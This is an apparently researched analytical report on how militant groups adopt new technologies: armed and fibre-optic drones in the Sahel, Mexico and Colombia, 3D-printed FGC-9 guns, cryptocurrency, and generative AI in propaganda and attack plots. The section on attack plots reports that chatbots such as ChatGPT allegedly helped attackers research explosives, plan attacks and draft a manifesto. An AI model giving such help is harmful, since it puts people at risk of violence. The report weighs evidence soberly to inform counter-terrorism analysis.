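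The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg separatist group in northern Mali, has used drones in fewer attacks but has developed its drone capabilities further. Its predecessor carried out its first drone strike in July 2024. In June 2025 the FLA hit a Russian convoy with an FPV drone carrying an anti-tank warhead, and in March 2026 it sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport. The FLA and JNIM have also fought together, giving them opportunities to learn from each other.

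In Nigeria, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) first used armed drones against an army base on 24 December 2024. Islamic State's affiliate in the Sahel may have first used them in January 2026, when it attacked the airport and air base at Niamey, the capital of Niger. Serwat (2026), in *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack*, cautions that some reports describe only mortars and rocket-propelled grenades.

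The trend is more reliable than any of the totals, which vary a great deal. According to Channel Africa's *Jihadist groups expand drone warfare across West Africa*, ACLED had recorded at least 69 drone strikes by JNIM since 2023 and around 20 by the two Islamic State affiliates. Dutch Caribbean News' *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* cites ACLED for another 28 by the FLA in 2024 and 2025. Together these come to about 117, less than half of Lyammouri and Milnes's total. Their study covers a few more months, but it must also have used different sources or a broader definition.

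#### Pakistan and Syria

Militants in Pakistan have been slower to adopt drones. Dass (2025), in *Nascent Adoption*, lists at least six suspected drone attacks by the Hafiz Gul Bahadur Group between July and September 2024, and an alleged one by the Pakistani Taliban in February 2025. The attacks did little damage. Dass attributes the slow adoption to the groups' lack of technical expertise and to their already having more lethal weapons, which meant drones were not clearly worth the trouble. This fits the argument that militants are cautious about new weapons as long as their old ones still work.

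In Syria, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham built a drone unit, the Shaheen brigade, which did its own research and trained pilots. Dass says the brigade had been doing this for more than ten years and played a key role in the 2024 offensive that took Damascus. This is the clearest case of drones helping a non-state group win a war, though the group had also spent years governing territory and preparing its forces.

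#### Mexico and Colombia

Mexican drug cartels are among the heaviest users. The table below shows the annual number of cartel drone attacks, taken from *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026). Attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023 alone. The Jalisco New Generation Cartel has its own unit of drone operators, and Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that it was responsible for 42 incidents and 21 deaths from 2021 to 2025. Those figures come from NCITE (2026), an American counter-terrorism research centre, which used publicly available information. Those incidents were about a fifth of the attacks linked to a particular cartel, which implies a total of only about 210 in five years, so most cartel attacks evidently do not appear in public reports that name the attacker.

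Some cartel members may have gone to Ukraine to learn FPV drone tactics. KEDT (2026), a Texas public broadcaster, cites a July 2025 Defense News report that Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating Latin Americans with alleged cartel ties who had joined the country's International Legion. Mexico's National Intelligence Center had warned that some volunteers were there specifically to learn these tactics. If so, they were looking for tacit knowledge. But training in Ukraine cannot explain how cartel bombing began, because attacks had already increased twentyfold in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion. Small Wars Journal dates the first reported cartel use of an FPV drone to about May 2025.

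Colombia's increase came later, more than twenty years after the army found the FARC's nine drones. According to The Guardian, ACLED found drone attacks in 12 municipalities in 2024 and 41 in 2025, by which time almost all the major armed groups were believed to have armed drones. ADF Magazine, which covers African militaries, gives a much lower figure for all of Africa.

| Drone attacks recorded | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
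|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican cartels (Kempkey and colleagues) | 5 | 107 | 233 | 260 by June | – | – |
| Colombia (defence ministry) | – | – | – | 0 | 61 | 333 |
| Colombia (ACLED) | – | – | – | – | 38 | 149 |
| Africa (ADF Magazine) | – | – | – | – | about 20 | nearly 60 |

### Which groups adopt drones

*The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, by Chávez and Swed, compared drone users with non-users among 998 armed groups from 1995 to 2019. Ties to other groups were the strongest predictor of a drone programme. Groups that were sponsored by Iran, attacked more intensively or dealt in drugs were also more likely to take up drones. These results show that earlier writers took too narrow a view when they tended to see drones as a tool of Iranian-backed jihadists with territory in the Middle East.

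Most groups had not adopted drones. In a 2020 article, Chávez and Swed counted 40 groups that used them, about 4 per cent of the 998 if the two datasets cover the same groups.

The importance of ties fits Dass's account of knowledge transfer. In late 2024 Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to teach ISWAP's fighters to operate drones, and specialists from the Lake Chad area later went to the Sahel. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen took up drones in 2023 with help from the Houthis, despite their ideological differences. Still, the statistical result does not prove that ties cause adoption, because well-connected groups may also be richer or better organised. The data also end before most of the second wave.

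An explanation for why a group has not adopted drones can quickly go out of date. *Miniature Menace*, an earlier American military article, argued that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement from which ISWAP split, had not adopted drones because it lacked an international network for importing them. That explanation was reasonable at the time, and ISWAP's later progress with foreign trainers supports it. But the obstacle had proved temporary by the end of 2024.

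State sponsorship still affects drone quality. A study summarised in Seldon's *New Research Compares How Terrorist Groups and Cartels Are Using Drones* found that Iranian-backed groups had progressed furthest, using military drones for precision strikes. Terrorist groups without a sponsor were more like the Mexican cartels, using commercial drones with improvised modifications. Rebels in Myanmar adopted drones rapidly without such a sponsor. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes this to commercial parts, open-source knowledge, improvised production and informal networks for sharing what they learned.

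### Were later adopters faster?

Later adopters took longer to start using drones but improved faster once they did. Islamic State first used drones around 2013 or 2014 and was bombing effectively by early 2017, about four years after good consumer models appeared. JNIM carried out its first drone strike ten years after those models appeared, and nearly seven years after Islamic State had shown that an armed drone could kill.

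The later a group started using drones, the faster it advanced. JNIM took 17 months to get from its first drone strike to using FPV drones. The FLA and its predecessor took at most 11 months, and ISWAP used FPV drones in its first drone strike. Lyammouri and Milnes find that the lag between one group adopting a capability and the next group doing so has fallen to as little as two months. Each newcomer could buy better products than the one before and copy methods that others had already tested.

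These intervals leave out unseen preparation. Lyammouri and Milnes used training data from Ukraine, adjusted for conditions in the Sahel, to estimate what each attack required. They estimate that JNIM's first bombing took about three months to prepare. The attack on Gao, in which 18 pilots reportedly flew the 25 drones, took an estimated 8,600 hours of training and 180 practice drones, with preparation starting as early as July 2024. These are model estimates that no captured document or defector has confirmed. If they are roughly right, the FLA was preparing for its most advanced attack at about the time of its first simple one.

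The same study suggests that supply now limits these groups more than skill does. In April 2026 the FLA and JNIM attacked several Malian cities at once, yet the FLA's footage from Kidal showed only four FPV strikes. Ukraine, by comparison, produced an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024. A group can copy a tactic from a video, but it needs an industry or a state sponsor to use it on Ukraine's scale.

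### Jamming and other defences

Most armies in the Sahel had little defence against drones. Lyammouri and Milnes found that counter-drone systems engaged in only ten of the 245 incidents, and elsewhere they describe Gao as the only case where an active system was credited with engaging drones. A Russian surface-to-air missile system there reportedly shot down 12 drones in the first wave but failed against the second. Satellite images showed no major damage to the airport, so either the defence did better than that account suggests or the drones that got through did little harm.

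Some drones are now controlled through a fibre-optic cable that they trail behind them, so they have no radio link to jam. Bomb-makers in Iraq had likewise responded to jammers by going back to wires. The FLA has had fibre-optic drones since July 2025, according to Lyammouri and Milnes. In April 2026, two of its drones reached an army position near Aguelhok despite reported jamming, although only one exploded. The FLA may have used cables or some other method to get past the jamming.

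Better equipment would help, but less against fibre-optic drones than against ordinary ones. In Lyammouri and Milnes's simulation, a site with several integrated defences stopped about 90 per cent of ordinary drones and 51 per cent of fibre-optic ones, though these figures depend on the model's assumptions. Such a site would also have about six interceptors ready, far too few for an attack like the one on Gao. No counter-drone system stops the fighters who arrive on motorcycles at the same time.

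The war in Myanmar is a longer contest in which both sides use drones heavily. Cheap drones helped the rebels win unprecedented victories over the army. With Chinese and Russian support, the army then deployed countermeasures and made better use of its own drones, which War on the Rocks says "blunted the rebels' advantage but not erased it". Both sides have since turned to FPV drones, fibre-optic cables and thermal cameras, and neither controls low-altitude airspace.

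## 3D-printed guns and cryptocurrency: two slow adoptions

The rebels in Myanmar who took up drones quickly also fought with 3D-printed guns, but few other militants have done so. Cryptocurrency has also spread slowly among militants, although governments were already preparing in 2014 for terrorists to use it. In both cases, most militants already had something that worked. Including these cases reduces the selection bias that would come from studying only dynamite, Telegram and drones.

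### Printed guns before 2020

A 3D printer builds an object from a digital file, usually in thin layers of plastic. On 5 May 2013 Defense Distributed, an American group that develops guns, published the files for the Liberator, the first pistol made almost entirely this way. *Printing Terror* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2024) reports that people downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days. Within a week two British journalists had printed the parts and carried them onto a Eurostar train. An Israeli television crew took an assembled Liberator into parliament the same year. Politicians and newspapers warned of hijackings and assassinations.

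Eleven years later, Veilleux-Lepage wrote that none of this had happened. (In December 2024, police in Pennsylvania found a 3D-printed pistol on the man they arrested over the killing of a health insurance executive in New York.) Guns made almost entirely of plastic are less reliable than factory-made ones and wear out sooner. Militants had also made their own guns before. The IRA produced revolvers and shotguns to supplement the guns it smuggled in, and insurgents in South America made about 5,000 copies of a Swedish submachine gun. A group with a workshop or a smuggling route had little to gain from a printer, but lone attackers and small cells usually have neither, so they had more reason to want one.

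The gunman who attacked the synagogue in Halle on 9 October 2019 was one of them, but he did not choose home-made guns out of necessity. Five of his six guns were home-made and one was factory-made. The first of three aims in his manifesto was to prove that improvised weapons worked, for the benefit of sympathisers who could not get factory-made ones. He knew that his home-made guns might fail, and they jammed repeatedly. He never got into the synagogue, where he had hoped to carry out a massacre, but he killed a passer-by outside and another person at a nearby Turkish restaurant.

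The attack failed as a demonstration, but it is weak evidence about printing because the guns were mostly metal and wood, with some printed parts. It shows more clearly that home-made guns can fail during an attack, which was already known.

### Better designs and more arrests

In March 2020 a designer using the name JStark1809 released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun that combines printed parts with metal ones. It was designed for people in countries with strict gun laws, whereas earlier designs had mostly suited Americans, who can legally buy many gun parts. Pauwels and Herbach (2024), in *Buy It, Steal It, Print It*, consider it as lethal as a factory-made equivalent.

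Veilleux-Lepage collected 35 cases worldwide, from January 2017 to June 2024, in which far-right extremists made or tried to get printed guns, or had the files for them. There were two cases before 2020, four in 2020, eight in 2021, eight in 2022 and eleven in 2023. His database has since grown to more than 52 cases, according to the Program on Extremism's *Ghost Guns, Real Violence*.

The Council of Europe suggests that the Halle attack encouraged the far right's interest in printed guns, but the new design, the FGC-9, probably mattered more. Of the 23 people or groups in the database who clearly tried to make or buy a printed gun, at least 15 wanted an FGC-9 or a variant of it. This fits the idea that militants benefit when others improve a product, although here hobbyists rather than a company made the improvements.

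The counts need careful interpretation. Twelve of the 35 cases involved only files. Britain has the most cases, nine, partly because its prosecutors readily use terrorism law against people who possess such files. Some cases take years to come to light. In September 2021, Australian police arrested a man in Adelaide who had made an FGC-9, but his white nationalist motive became public only at his trial in May 2024. Others may never be settled. An American airman who killed two people in 2020 had bought a printed device that makes a rifle fire automatically, but the court records do not show whether he used it in the attacks.

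Extremists account for only a small part of the growth in printed guns. RSIS's *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism* counts 165 arrests, raids and discoveries of all kinds between 2013 and March 2024. The trade press article *3D Printed Gun Arrests in 2024 Steady, Yet Lower than 2023* gives higher figures, with one arrest in 2013, 142 in 2023 and 64 in the first half of 2024. Many of the non-extremists involved are criminals, who can sell a printed gun for several times what it cost to make. According to The Conversation's *Gun control is dead and we killed it*, three men in 2023 became the first people convicted in Britain of trying to supply printed guns to criminal groups, and received 37 years in prison between them.

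Some extremists have produced working 3D-printed guns. Finnish police arrested a four-man neo-Nazi cell that had four FGC-9s and had filmed its members test-firing their weapons. The case led to Finland's first terrorism convictions linked to the far right. But the arrests came before the cell could attack anyone, so this was not effective use.

Rebels in Myanmar used the 3D-printed FGC-9 mainly in ambushes, and Veilleux-Lepage describes it as an essential part of the resistance to the military government. It took on this role within about four years of the design's release. The rebels were short of weapons, had somewhere to make them and were fighting a war in which a mediocre gun was much better than none. Fighters in Chechnya had earlier used crude home-made submachine guns in a similar way, to ambush soldiers and take their better weapons.

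Whether printed guns count as a slow adoption therefore depends on the starting date. The Halle attack came more than six years after the Liberator's release, and the printed parts used in it were minor. The Adelaide arrest came 18 months after the FGC-9's release. Much of the delay was because hobbyists needed time to design a gun worth having. Even with that gun available, extremists outside Myanmar have so far made little use of it.

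### Why ordinary weapons usually won

Pauwels and Herbach studied 118 cases from January 2019 to April 2024 in which far-right extremists in Europe had guns or tried to get them. Open sources showed how they got or tried to get the guns in 95 of these cases. Many used more than one method, so a case can appear in several rows of the table.

| How far-right extremists in Europe got guns, or tried to | Cases |
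|---|---|
| Legally, including imitation guns | 41 |
| 3D printing, including searching for or sharing designs | 17 |
| Illicit market and smuggling | 15 |
| Other home-made guns | 15 |
| Theft or capture | 12 |
| Converting or reactivating guns | 8 |

Only ten of the 17 printing cases produced a gun or a component, so the total, which is about the same as for the illicit market, overstates how often printing supplied weapons. The figure for legal guns is also somewhat inflated, because airsoft guns and other imitations appear in 20 cases. Still, at least 13 cases involved a sport-shooting licence, and the gunmen who killed 69 people on the Norwegian island of Utøya in 2011 and ten in Hanau, Germany, in 2020 used legal weapons. Others took a gun from a relative, like the man who killed two people in Bratislava in 2022 with a weapon from his father's safe.

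For people with options like these, printing a gun adds work and another chance of failure. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2022) reviewed nine early cases and concluded that printing was not a shortcut to getting a gun because it still took considerable time and effort. It remained unclear whether printing had made attacks quicker to prepare.

If this explanation is right, printed guns should appeal most where ordinary ones are hardest to get. The evidence partly supports that. Britain, which bans nearly all handguns, has the most cases, although its prosecution policy may account for some of them. Veilleux-Lepage found 19 cases that were part of a violent plot, and in 13 of them the plotters planned to use only printed guns.

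But at least six of the 23 people or groups who tried to make or buy a printed gun already had ordinary ones. Some wanted more weapons or ones that were harder to trace. Others saw the gun as a symbol of defiance towards the state, and one American painted swastikas on his printer. Younger suspects have also had both kinds of gun. *Gen-Zs and Ghost Guns* (Dass, 2025) describes a 13-year-old in Washington state who was arrested for threatening a school shooting and had 23 guns, several of them printed.

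Most terrorist attackers in Europe do not use a gun. According to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), member states reported 45 completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks in 2025. Fifteen were stabbings, eleven bombings, seven arson attacks and only five shootings. Lone attackers carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks, and nine of those 12 used a blade. Europol reports continuing interest in printed weapons, and Portuguese police arrested four people in June 2025 on suspicion of making or possessing them for terrorism. But attackers can also choose factory-made guns or kitchen knives, and buying a kitchen knife arouses no suspicion.

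Jihadists have been slower than the far right to take up printed guns. *3D-Printed Warfare* (Elkind, 2026) attributes this largely to jihadist propaganda, which recommends knives, vehicles and fire and presents attacks such as the 2016 Nice truck attack as models. Elkind also suggests that jihadists may be waiting for a religious ruling on printed weapons. That seems less likely to matter, since an unofficial pro-Islamic State outlet recommended the FGC-9 in October 2024 without such a ruling.

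Jihadists' interest in 3D printing is growing, though few cases are known. In September 2025 American prosecutors charged a former National Guard member who had tried to send printed gun parts to al-Qaeda, including more than 100 devices for converting guns to automatic fire. His contact was an undercover agent. Other jihadists have wanted printers to make drones. A British student received a life sentence in 2023 after building a drone for Islamic State, and Belgian police found a printer in October 2025 when they arrested three men suspected of planning an attack with an explosive drone. Elkind expects that a successful jihadist attack using 3D printing would encourage many more attempts.

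### Cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency is digital money that people can send without a bank. The first, Bitcoin, dates from 2009. Many kinds of criminals adopted it, partly because they believed it was anonymous and partly because anti-money-laundering rules did not apply to it at first. It also seemed to suit terrorist groups, since they often need to move money across borders. Canada took measures against this risk in 2014, and the US Navy warned that year that virtual currency would make terrorist financing faster and harder to see. In 2025, the Council of Europe found that virtual currency had not yet had such an effect.

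Hamas's armed wing publicly asked supporters for cryptocurrency, then in 2023 told them to stop sending it. In June of that year the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units, reported that one terrorist group had stopped raising money this way because of "successful government efforts to identify and prosecute donors". The Council of Europe, which quotes this, does not identify the group, but the description fits Hamas. When cryptocurrency put its donors at risk, the group could give it up because the older ways of sending money still worked.

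Islamic State's interest in cryptocurrency grew from about 2020, eleven years after Bitcoin appeared, but its branches differ widely in how much they use it. The central leadership still relies mainly on cash couriers and hawala, an informal system in which a customer pays a broker in one place and the broker's associate pays out in another. The branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan, known as ISKP, and the network in eastern and southern Africa have made growing but limited use of cryptocurrency. There is little evidence that the groups in Mozambique and the Democratic Republic of the Congo use it. There is also little evidence that ISWAP, the Nigerian branch, uses it, although ISWAP took up armed drones in 2024. A group's readiness to adopt one technology is therefore a poor guide to whether it will adopt another.

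The Council of Europe gives several reasons for the slow uptake:

- **Traceability.** Investigators have repeatedly linked transactions to individual users, and courts in several countries have convicted people on that evidence.
- **Price swings.** A donation may lose much of its value before anyone spends it. Coins designed for greater anonymity are especially volatile, so a group that tries to solve the first problem makes this one worse.
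- **Difficulty of spending it.** Fighters need cash for food, fuel and wages, and many of the places where they operate have few exchanges that will convert cryptocurrency.
- **Working alternatives.** Many attackers in Europe pay for their own attacks from wages, benefits or loans, and have no need to move money secretly. Groups abroad already have couriers and hawala.

The last two reasons help explain the differences between branches. Researchers cited by the Council of Europe think a branch is more likely to use cryptocurrency if its country has a developed cryptocurrency market and if the branch has a strong reason to avoid banks. The older methods are also improving. Europol notes that hawala brokers have added online services, so cryptocurrency now competes with a better version of hawala than existed in 2009.

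The amounts in individual cases vary widely. In 2024, Spanish police arrested a man they accused of sending Islamic State nearly €200,000 in cryptocurrency. In March 2025, a German court sentenced another man to three years for offences that included sending the group $1,675.59. Neither the Council of Europe nor Europol estimates what share of terrorist funds moves this way, and a sound estimate would be hard to make. It would be too low if investigators missed transfers, but counting every case in which a suspect owned cryptocurrency would inflate it, because many young people now own some for ordinary reasons.

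### The lesson for AI and its limit

These cases suggest that a forecast of AI misuse should compare AI with whatever a militant would otherwise use. A man who intends to stab strangers gains little from a chatbot or a printed gun. AI is likely to make more difference to people whose alternatives are poor, as the FGC-9 did for rebels without rifles. Cryptocurrency donors trusted a system that recorded their transactions, and people who put incriminating questions to a hosted chatbot may make the same mistake. If so, they would adopt the technology quickly but be easier to catch.

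The comparison is much less useful for predicting when militants will first try AI. Printed guns and cryptocurrency had few ordinary users for years. Good printers became affordable only after important patents expired, and owners still had to learn to use the machines. Chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people quickly, often free and on phones they already had. Trying one takes minutes, so a user loses almost nothing if the answer is useless. Militants will therefore probably experiment with chatbots far sooner than they did with printed guns or Bitcoin, even where the benefit is small.

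An existing tool can also lose its advantage. Printed guns were a poor choice for seven years, until a single design made them plausible for people who could not get anything else. Chatbots have improved much faster than printed guns did, so a finding that one version adds little to a web search may not hold for the next version.

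## Generative AI in propaganda and in individual attack plots

Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video on request. It became a mass consumer product after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Islamic State supporters were experimenting with it within about a year. As with earlier technologies, militants mostly tried it for propaganda first. Since the start of 2025, a small but growing number of attackers and would-be attackers have also consulted chatbots while planning.

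### Propaganda

On 22 March 2024, Islamic State gunmen killed more than 130 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue outside Moscow. Soon afterwards, an AI-generated newsreader described the attack in Arabic in a video bulletin on the group's own chat platform. In May, similar bulletins claimed responsibility for attacks in Afghanistan, including one in Bamiyan.

*Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells 2025) credits these bulletins to ISKP, Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan, but Broekaert and Clarke, who monitor the group's online networks, attribute them to supporters. If Broekaert and Clarke are right, the bulletins are good evidence of first use but weak evidence that the organisation itself had adopted the technology. ISKP does seem to have been trying to adopt it, since CSIS cites reports that the group has run AI courses for its propagandists since 2023.

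Islamic State supporters began by using generative AI to make images, which Broekaert and Clarke first noticed in 2023. That August, nine months after ChatGPT's release, an unofficial pro-Islamic State outlet called the Qimam Electronic Foundation published advice on using the chatbot safely. Supporters later used AI to translate texts, turn them into speech and produce chants. Islamic State's official media also appear to have used AI for images and translation.

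The Moscow bulletin started an argument among supporters about whether Muslims could use tools trained on unbelievers' data. In later videos, supporters blurred the newsreader's face, apparently to respect a prohibition on creating lifelike beings. In June 2025, ISKP's English-language magazine, *Voice of Khorasan*, declared learning about AI a personal religious duty, a category that jihadist writers often apply to defensive war. It soon withdrew the label, reportedly after other jihadists mocked it, but kept the accompanying advice.

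That advice was basic. The magazine warned readers about privacy and suggested asking a chatbot for religiously acceptable business ideas, such as a modest fashion company. It mentioned translation and media work only briefly and did not discuss planning attacks. Broekaert and Clarke ran the magazine's main argument for adopting AI through a detection tool, which classed the passage as entirely AI-generated.

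Al-Qaeda's supporters were experimenting with generative AI at about the same time. In 2023, outlets sympathetic to the group circulated images that were probably AI-generated, and in 2024 one of them released a guide called "Amazing Ways to Use AI-Powered Chatbots". At least one al-Qaeda affiliate has offered workshops on making visual propaganda with AI. In July 2025 the United Nations reported that al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's Somali branch, was using AI to translate its messages into several languages.

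The far right has used AI-generated propaganda more widely, particularly anti-immigration images and videos in Italy, Germany, France and Ireland, but this may still be a small part of its propaganda. Wells cites an analysis of X posts by British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025, which found AI content in only about 2 per cent of them. This probably understates AI's role, because chatbot-written text is hard to recognise and one striking image can reach more people than fifty ordinary posts. The figure also covers public personalities who may never use violence, so it describes the wider movement better than its violent members.

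EU reports on 2024 flagged an unprecedented use of generative AI in extremist propaganda, according to EconoTimes' *EU Reports Find Younger Terror Suspects, Unprecedented AI Propaganda Use* (2026). Few people could use these tools before late 2022, so almost any regular use would be unprecedented. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) reported that MEMRI went further and announced a new era of terrorism. MEMRI had collected three years of examples of AI use by Islamic State, al-Qaeda, Hezbollah, the Houthis, Hamas and others. These examples are good evidence that many groups have tried AI, but they cannot show whether any of the experiments worked.

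Broekaert and Clarke find little evidence that AI has helped Islamic State reach a larger audience with its propaganda, recruit more successfully or lead more people to violence. They rightly add that a handful of extra recruits could still matter a great deal, but an effect that small would be very hard to detect.

### Why Wells thinks adoption has been slow

David Wells, a former head of research at the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, argued in September 2025 that militants had adopted generative AI slowly and through scattered experiments. His best example is the newsreader, which attracted worldwide attention in 2024 but did not become a standard format. Militants continued to make most of their propaganda with ordinary audio, video and image tools. Most of the Islamic State material came from supporters rather than official accounts. Wells found no clear surge in terrorist content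 online and no sign that AI-made propaganda was more appealing.

He contrasts this with organised crime. Criminals quickly began using deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) to defraud people and companies. They generated sexual images of children in vast quantities, made false identity documents, and created a market for chatbots without safeguards. AI also let people with less technical skill commit some kinds of cybercrime.

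Wells uses the contrast to test several explanations for militants' slowness. Lack of skill or money is an unlikely cause, since many of the tools are free and easy to use. Content moderation is also a poor explanation, because platforms would have to be catching AI-made terrorist material while missing the rest. Old leaders and rigid hierarchies might hold back a group like al-Qaeda, but long-established criminal organisations with similar structures have used AI.

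The remaining explanations are ideology, which constrains criminals much less, and the possibility that AI offers militants too little. Wells suggests that groups in the countries worst affected by terrorism may be doing well enough with their existing methods. He compares them to companies, citing a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study which found that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilot programmes had failed.

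The comparison with organised crime supports the second explanation more than the first. Fraudsters make money by deceiving people with false words, voices or pictures, which generative AI produces, whereas a bomber needs materials, a working device and access to a target. Militants also try to persuade people, but their propaganda was already cheap to make, and CSIS notes that most of it fails because it competes for attention with everything else online. A fairer test of ideology's effect would compare militants with criminals who gain equally little from AI, such as smugglers.

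Whether adoption was slow also depends on the milestone. Nine months from ChatGPT's release to a jihadist guide is quick by the standards of drones or encryption, so Wells's argument holds only for effective and routine use. Even there, the early pattern may be normal for Islamic State, because Broekaert and Clarke observe that its supporters usually test a technology before its official outlets endorse it. The events of 2023 to 2025 fit that sequence as well as a failure to adopt. Wells was also judging the models of mid-2025 from public evidence. In more recent interviews cited by ICCT, Boko Haram fighters describe much heavier use inside the group.

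### Al-Qaeda's patience and Islamic State's haste

Sara Harmouch, a terrorism researcher at George Washington University, argues in a 2026 article republished by Asia Times that the two main jihadist movements, Islamic State and al-Qaeda, think about AI differently because they plan on different timescales. Islamic State wanted a caliphate it could hold and display immediately, so it rewards supporters who produce visible results. Al-Qaeda expects a war lasting generations and believes that endurance will defeat an enemy with better technology. Most writing on the subject treats jihadists as a single kind of user.

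Harmouch's main example of haste is the withdrawn religious duty, because ISKP promoted the technology first and corrected its doctrine afterwards. For al-Qaeda, she points to the Anaziat Foundation, a sympathetic outlet. In 2025 it devoted six consecutive instalments of a series on the law of war to Arabic translations of Western strategic writing about whether AI changes the nature of war or only how people fight it. Al-Qaeda-linked channels also debated using AI for religious research, and some contributors said anyone who relied on it must be ignorant of religion.

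This account convincingly describes how the movements talk about AI, but it does not predict their behaviour very well. Members evidently use chatbots even when their movement's thinkers favour strategic patience. Harmouch herself finds that both movements use AI for propaganda, recruitment, security and planning. The al-Qaeda-linked chatbot guide came out in 2024, a year before ISKP's magazine covered the subject. The deadliest terrorist attack that investigators have connected with a chatbot, the Delhi bombing of November 2025, allegedly involved a cell linked to al-Qaeda.

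### Attack plots in Europe and North America

An attacker discussed his plans with a chatbot before ChatGPT existed. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged about 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot that he called Sarai and regarded as his partner. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, wrote that he knew of no other case in which someone had apparently discussed planning an attack with a chatbot. By December 2025, GNET was able to cite a growing number of such cases.

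In October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in the Netherlands, published *Tell me how to make a bomb*. The paper focuses on the operational use of generative AI in Europe and North America and leaves out propaganda. It reports that ICCT has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI since the beginning of 2025, and it analyses twelve violent plots with chatbot support. The difference matters little because eleven is only a minimum.

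ICCT's eleven plots equal only about a quarter of the 45 completed, failed and foiled attacks that Europol counted in the EU in 2025, and they are spread over nearly two years and two continents. The true share of plots that involved generative AI could be higher, because investigators do not always check a suspect's chatbot history.

European security services do not describe a transformation either. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova et al., 2026) examined 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found that the terrorist threat was broadly stable. Most of those reports date from 2025, so they are of little use for judging what happened in 2026.

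Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, compiled a separate database of attacks and plots and found a notable rise in AI use that year. They found that plotters used AI to learn about subjects such as explosives and avoiding detection, to visualise what they intended to do (for instance by generating images of the attack), and to refine their plans through conversation.

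Totals like these depend on what a researcher counts as AI. MEMRI's prominent examples include the New Orleans attack on New Year's Day 2025, in which a man inspired by Islamic State killed 14 people. Broekaert and Clarke describe him scouting the area with smart glasses, which is quite different from asking a chatbot how to carry out an attack.

The table below lists eight cases from Europe and North America since January 2025. They come from Wells, Broekaert and Clarke, ICCT, Euronews (2026) and *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026).

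| Case | Reported or alleged use of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Planning a vehicle explosion | Explosion; only the attacker died |
| Vienna, April 2025 | Violent fantasies and questions about explosives | Arrest; no imminent plot |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Writing a manifesto and preparing over six months | Attacker stabbed three girls |
| Palm Springs, California, May 2025 | Research on explosives | Explosion; only the attacker died |
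| New York, June 2025 | Help in making a bomb, according to the suspect | Suspect threw it onto subway tracks; arrest |
| France, 2025 | Plotting attacks on embassies and other targets | Arrest of a teenager |
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | Planning a school shooting | Attacker killed eight people |
| Montreal, August 2026 | Possible planning of a school attack | Arrest of a teenager |

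Five of the eight suspects carried out an attack, but only the Tumbler Ridge attacker killed anyone else. The share who attack is probably lower among all plotters who use AI, since police and journalists look much harder at someone's chat history after an attack than after a vague threat. Several of the cases may not be terrorism. The Tumbler Ridge and Pirkkala attacks appear in lists of extremist violence, but nobody has established a political motive for the Pirkkala stabbings.

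### Las Vegas and Pirkkala

Matthew Livelsberger, a decorated US Army special forces soldier, set off an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025 and died by suicide. He had used ChatGPT while planning it. The Counter Extremism Project's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism* calls this the first known criminal use of ChatGPT on such a scale in the United States.

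Livelsberger is a poor example of AI making a novice dangerous, because his military career had given him training and contacts that few lone attackers have, and he could have searched the web for whatever else he needed. The chatbot may have saved him time. Wells looked at this case, the Pirkkala case and the New York subway bomb, and found no sign in any of them that AI had supplied a capability that would otherwise have been difficult to get.

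In May 2025, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala. He had used ChatGPT over about six months to prepare for the attack and draft a manifesto, in which he said he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting". According to *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026), he allegedly shared the manifesto in WhatsApp groups, recorded the attack on Snapchat, and asked people online to save the video so that he could have it after his release.

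A knife attack requires almost no technical help, and teenagers wrote manifestos before chatbots existed, so if ChatGPT changed anything in Pirkkala, it was more likely the boy's commitment than his ability. Six months is a long time to keep a plan like this going alone, and a tool that always answers might have made it easier. But he also had an audience on WhatsApp and Snapchat, and the chatbot's influence can't be separated from theirs.

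The Palm Springs and New York cases are more relevant to whether AI gives attackers technical help, because explosives are dangerous to make and instructions are easy to misunderstand. In New York, however, the evidence that AI helped comes from the suspect's own statement. The Palm Springs bomber did research with a chatbot and then set off a working bomb, but people have also built working bombs using ordinary internet searches.

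### The Delhi bombing

In November 2025 a car bomb near Delhi's Red Fort killed 11 people. In May 2026 India's National Investigation Agency filed charges against members of a cell that it associated with al-Qaeda in the Indian Subcontinent, alleging that an engineer working with the cell had used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives. The case falls outside the regions ICCT covered, and it involved an organised cell rather than a lone attacker.

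The public allegations do not establish that ChatGPT contributed to the bombing, although the headline *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) implies that it did. According to CSIS's description of the charge sheet, the accused was trying to learn how to make a rocket, whereas the cell attacked with a car bomb. Some of what he learned may have been useful for both. He also used YouTube and, as an engineer, already had technical training.

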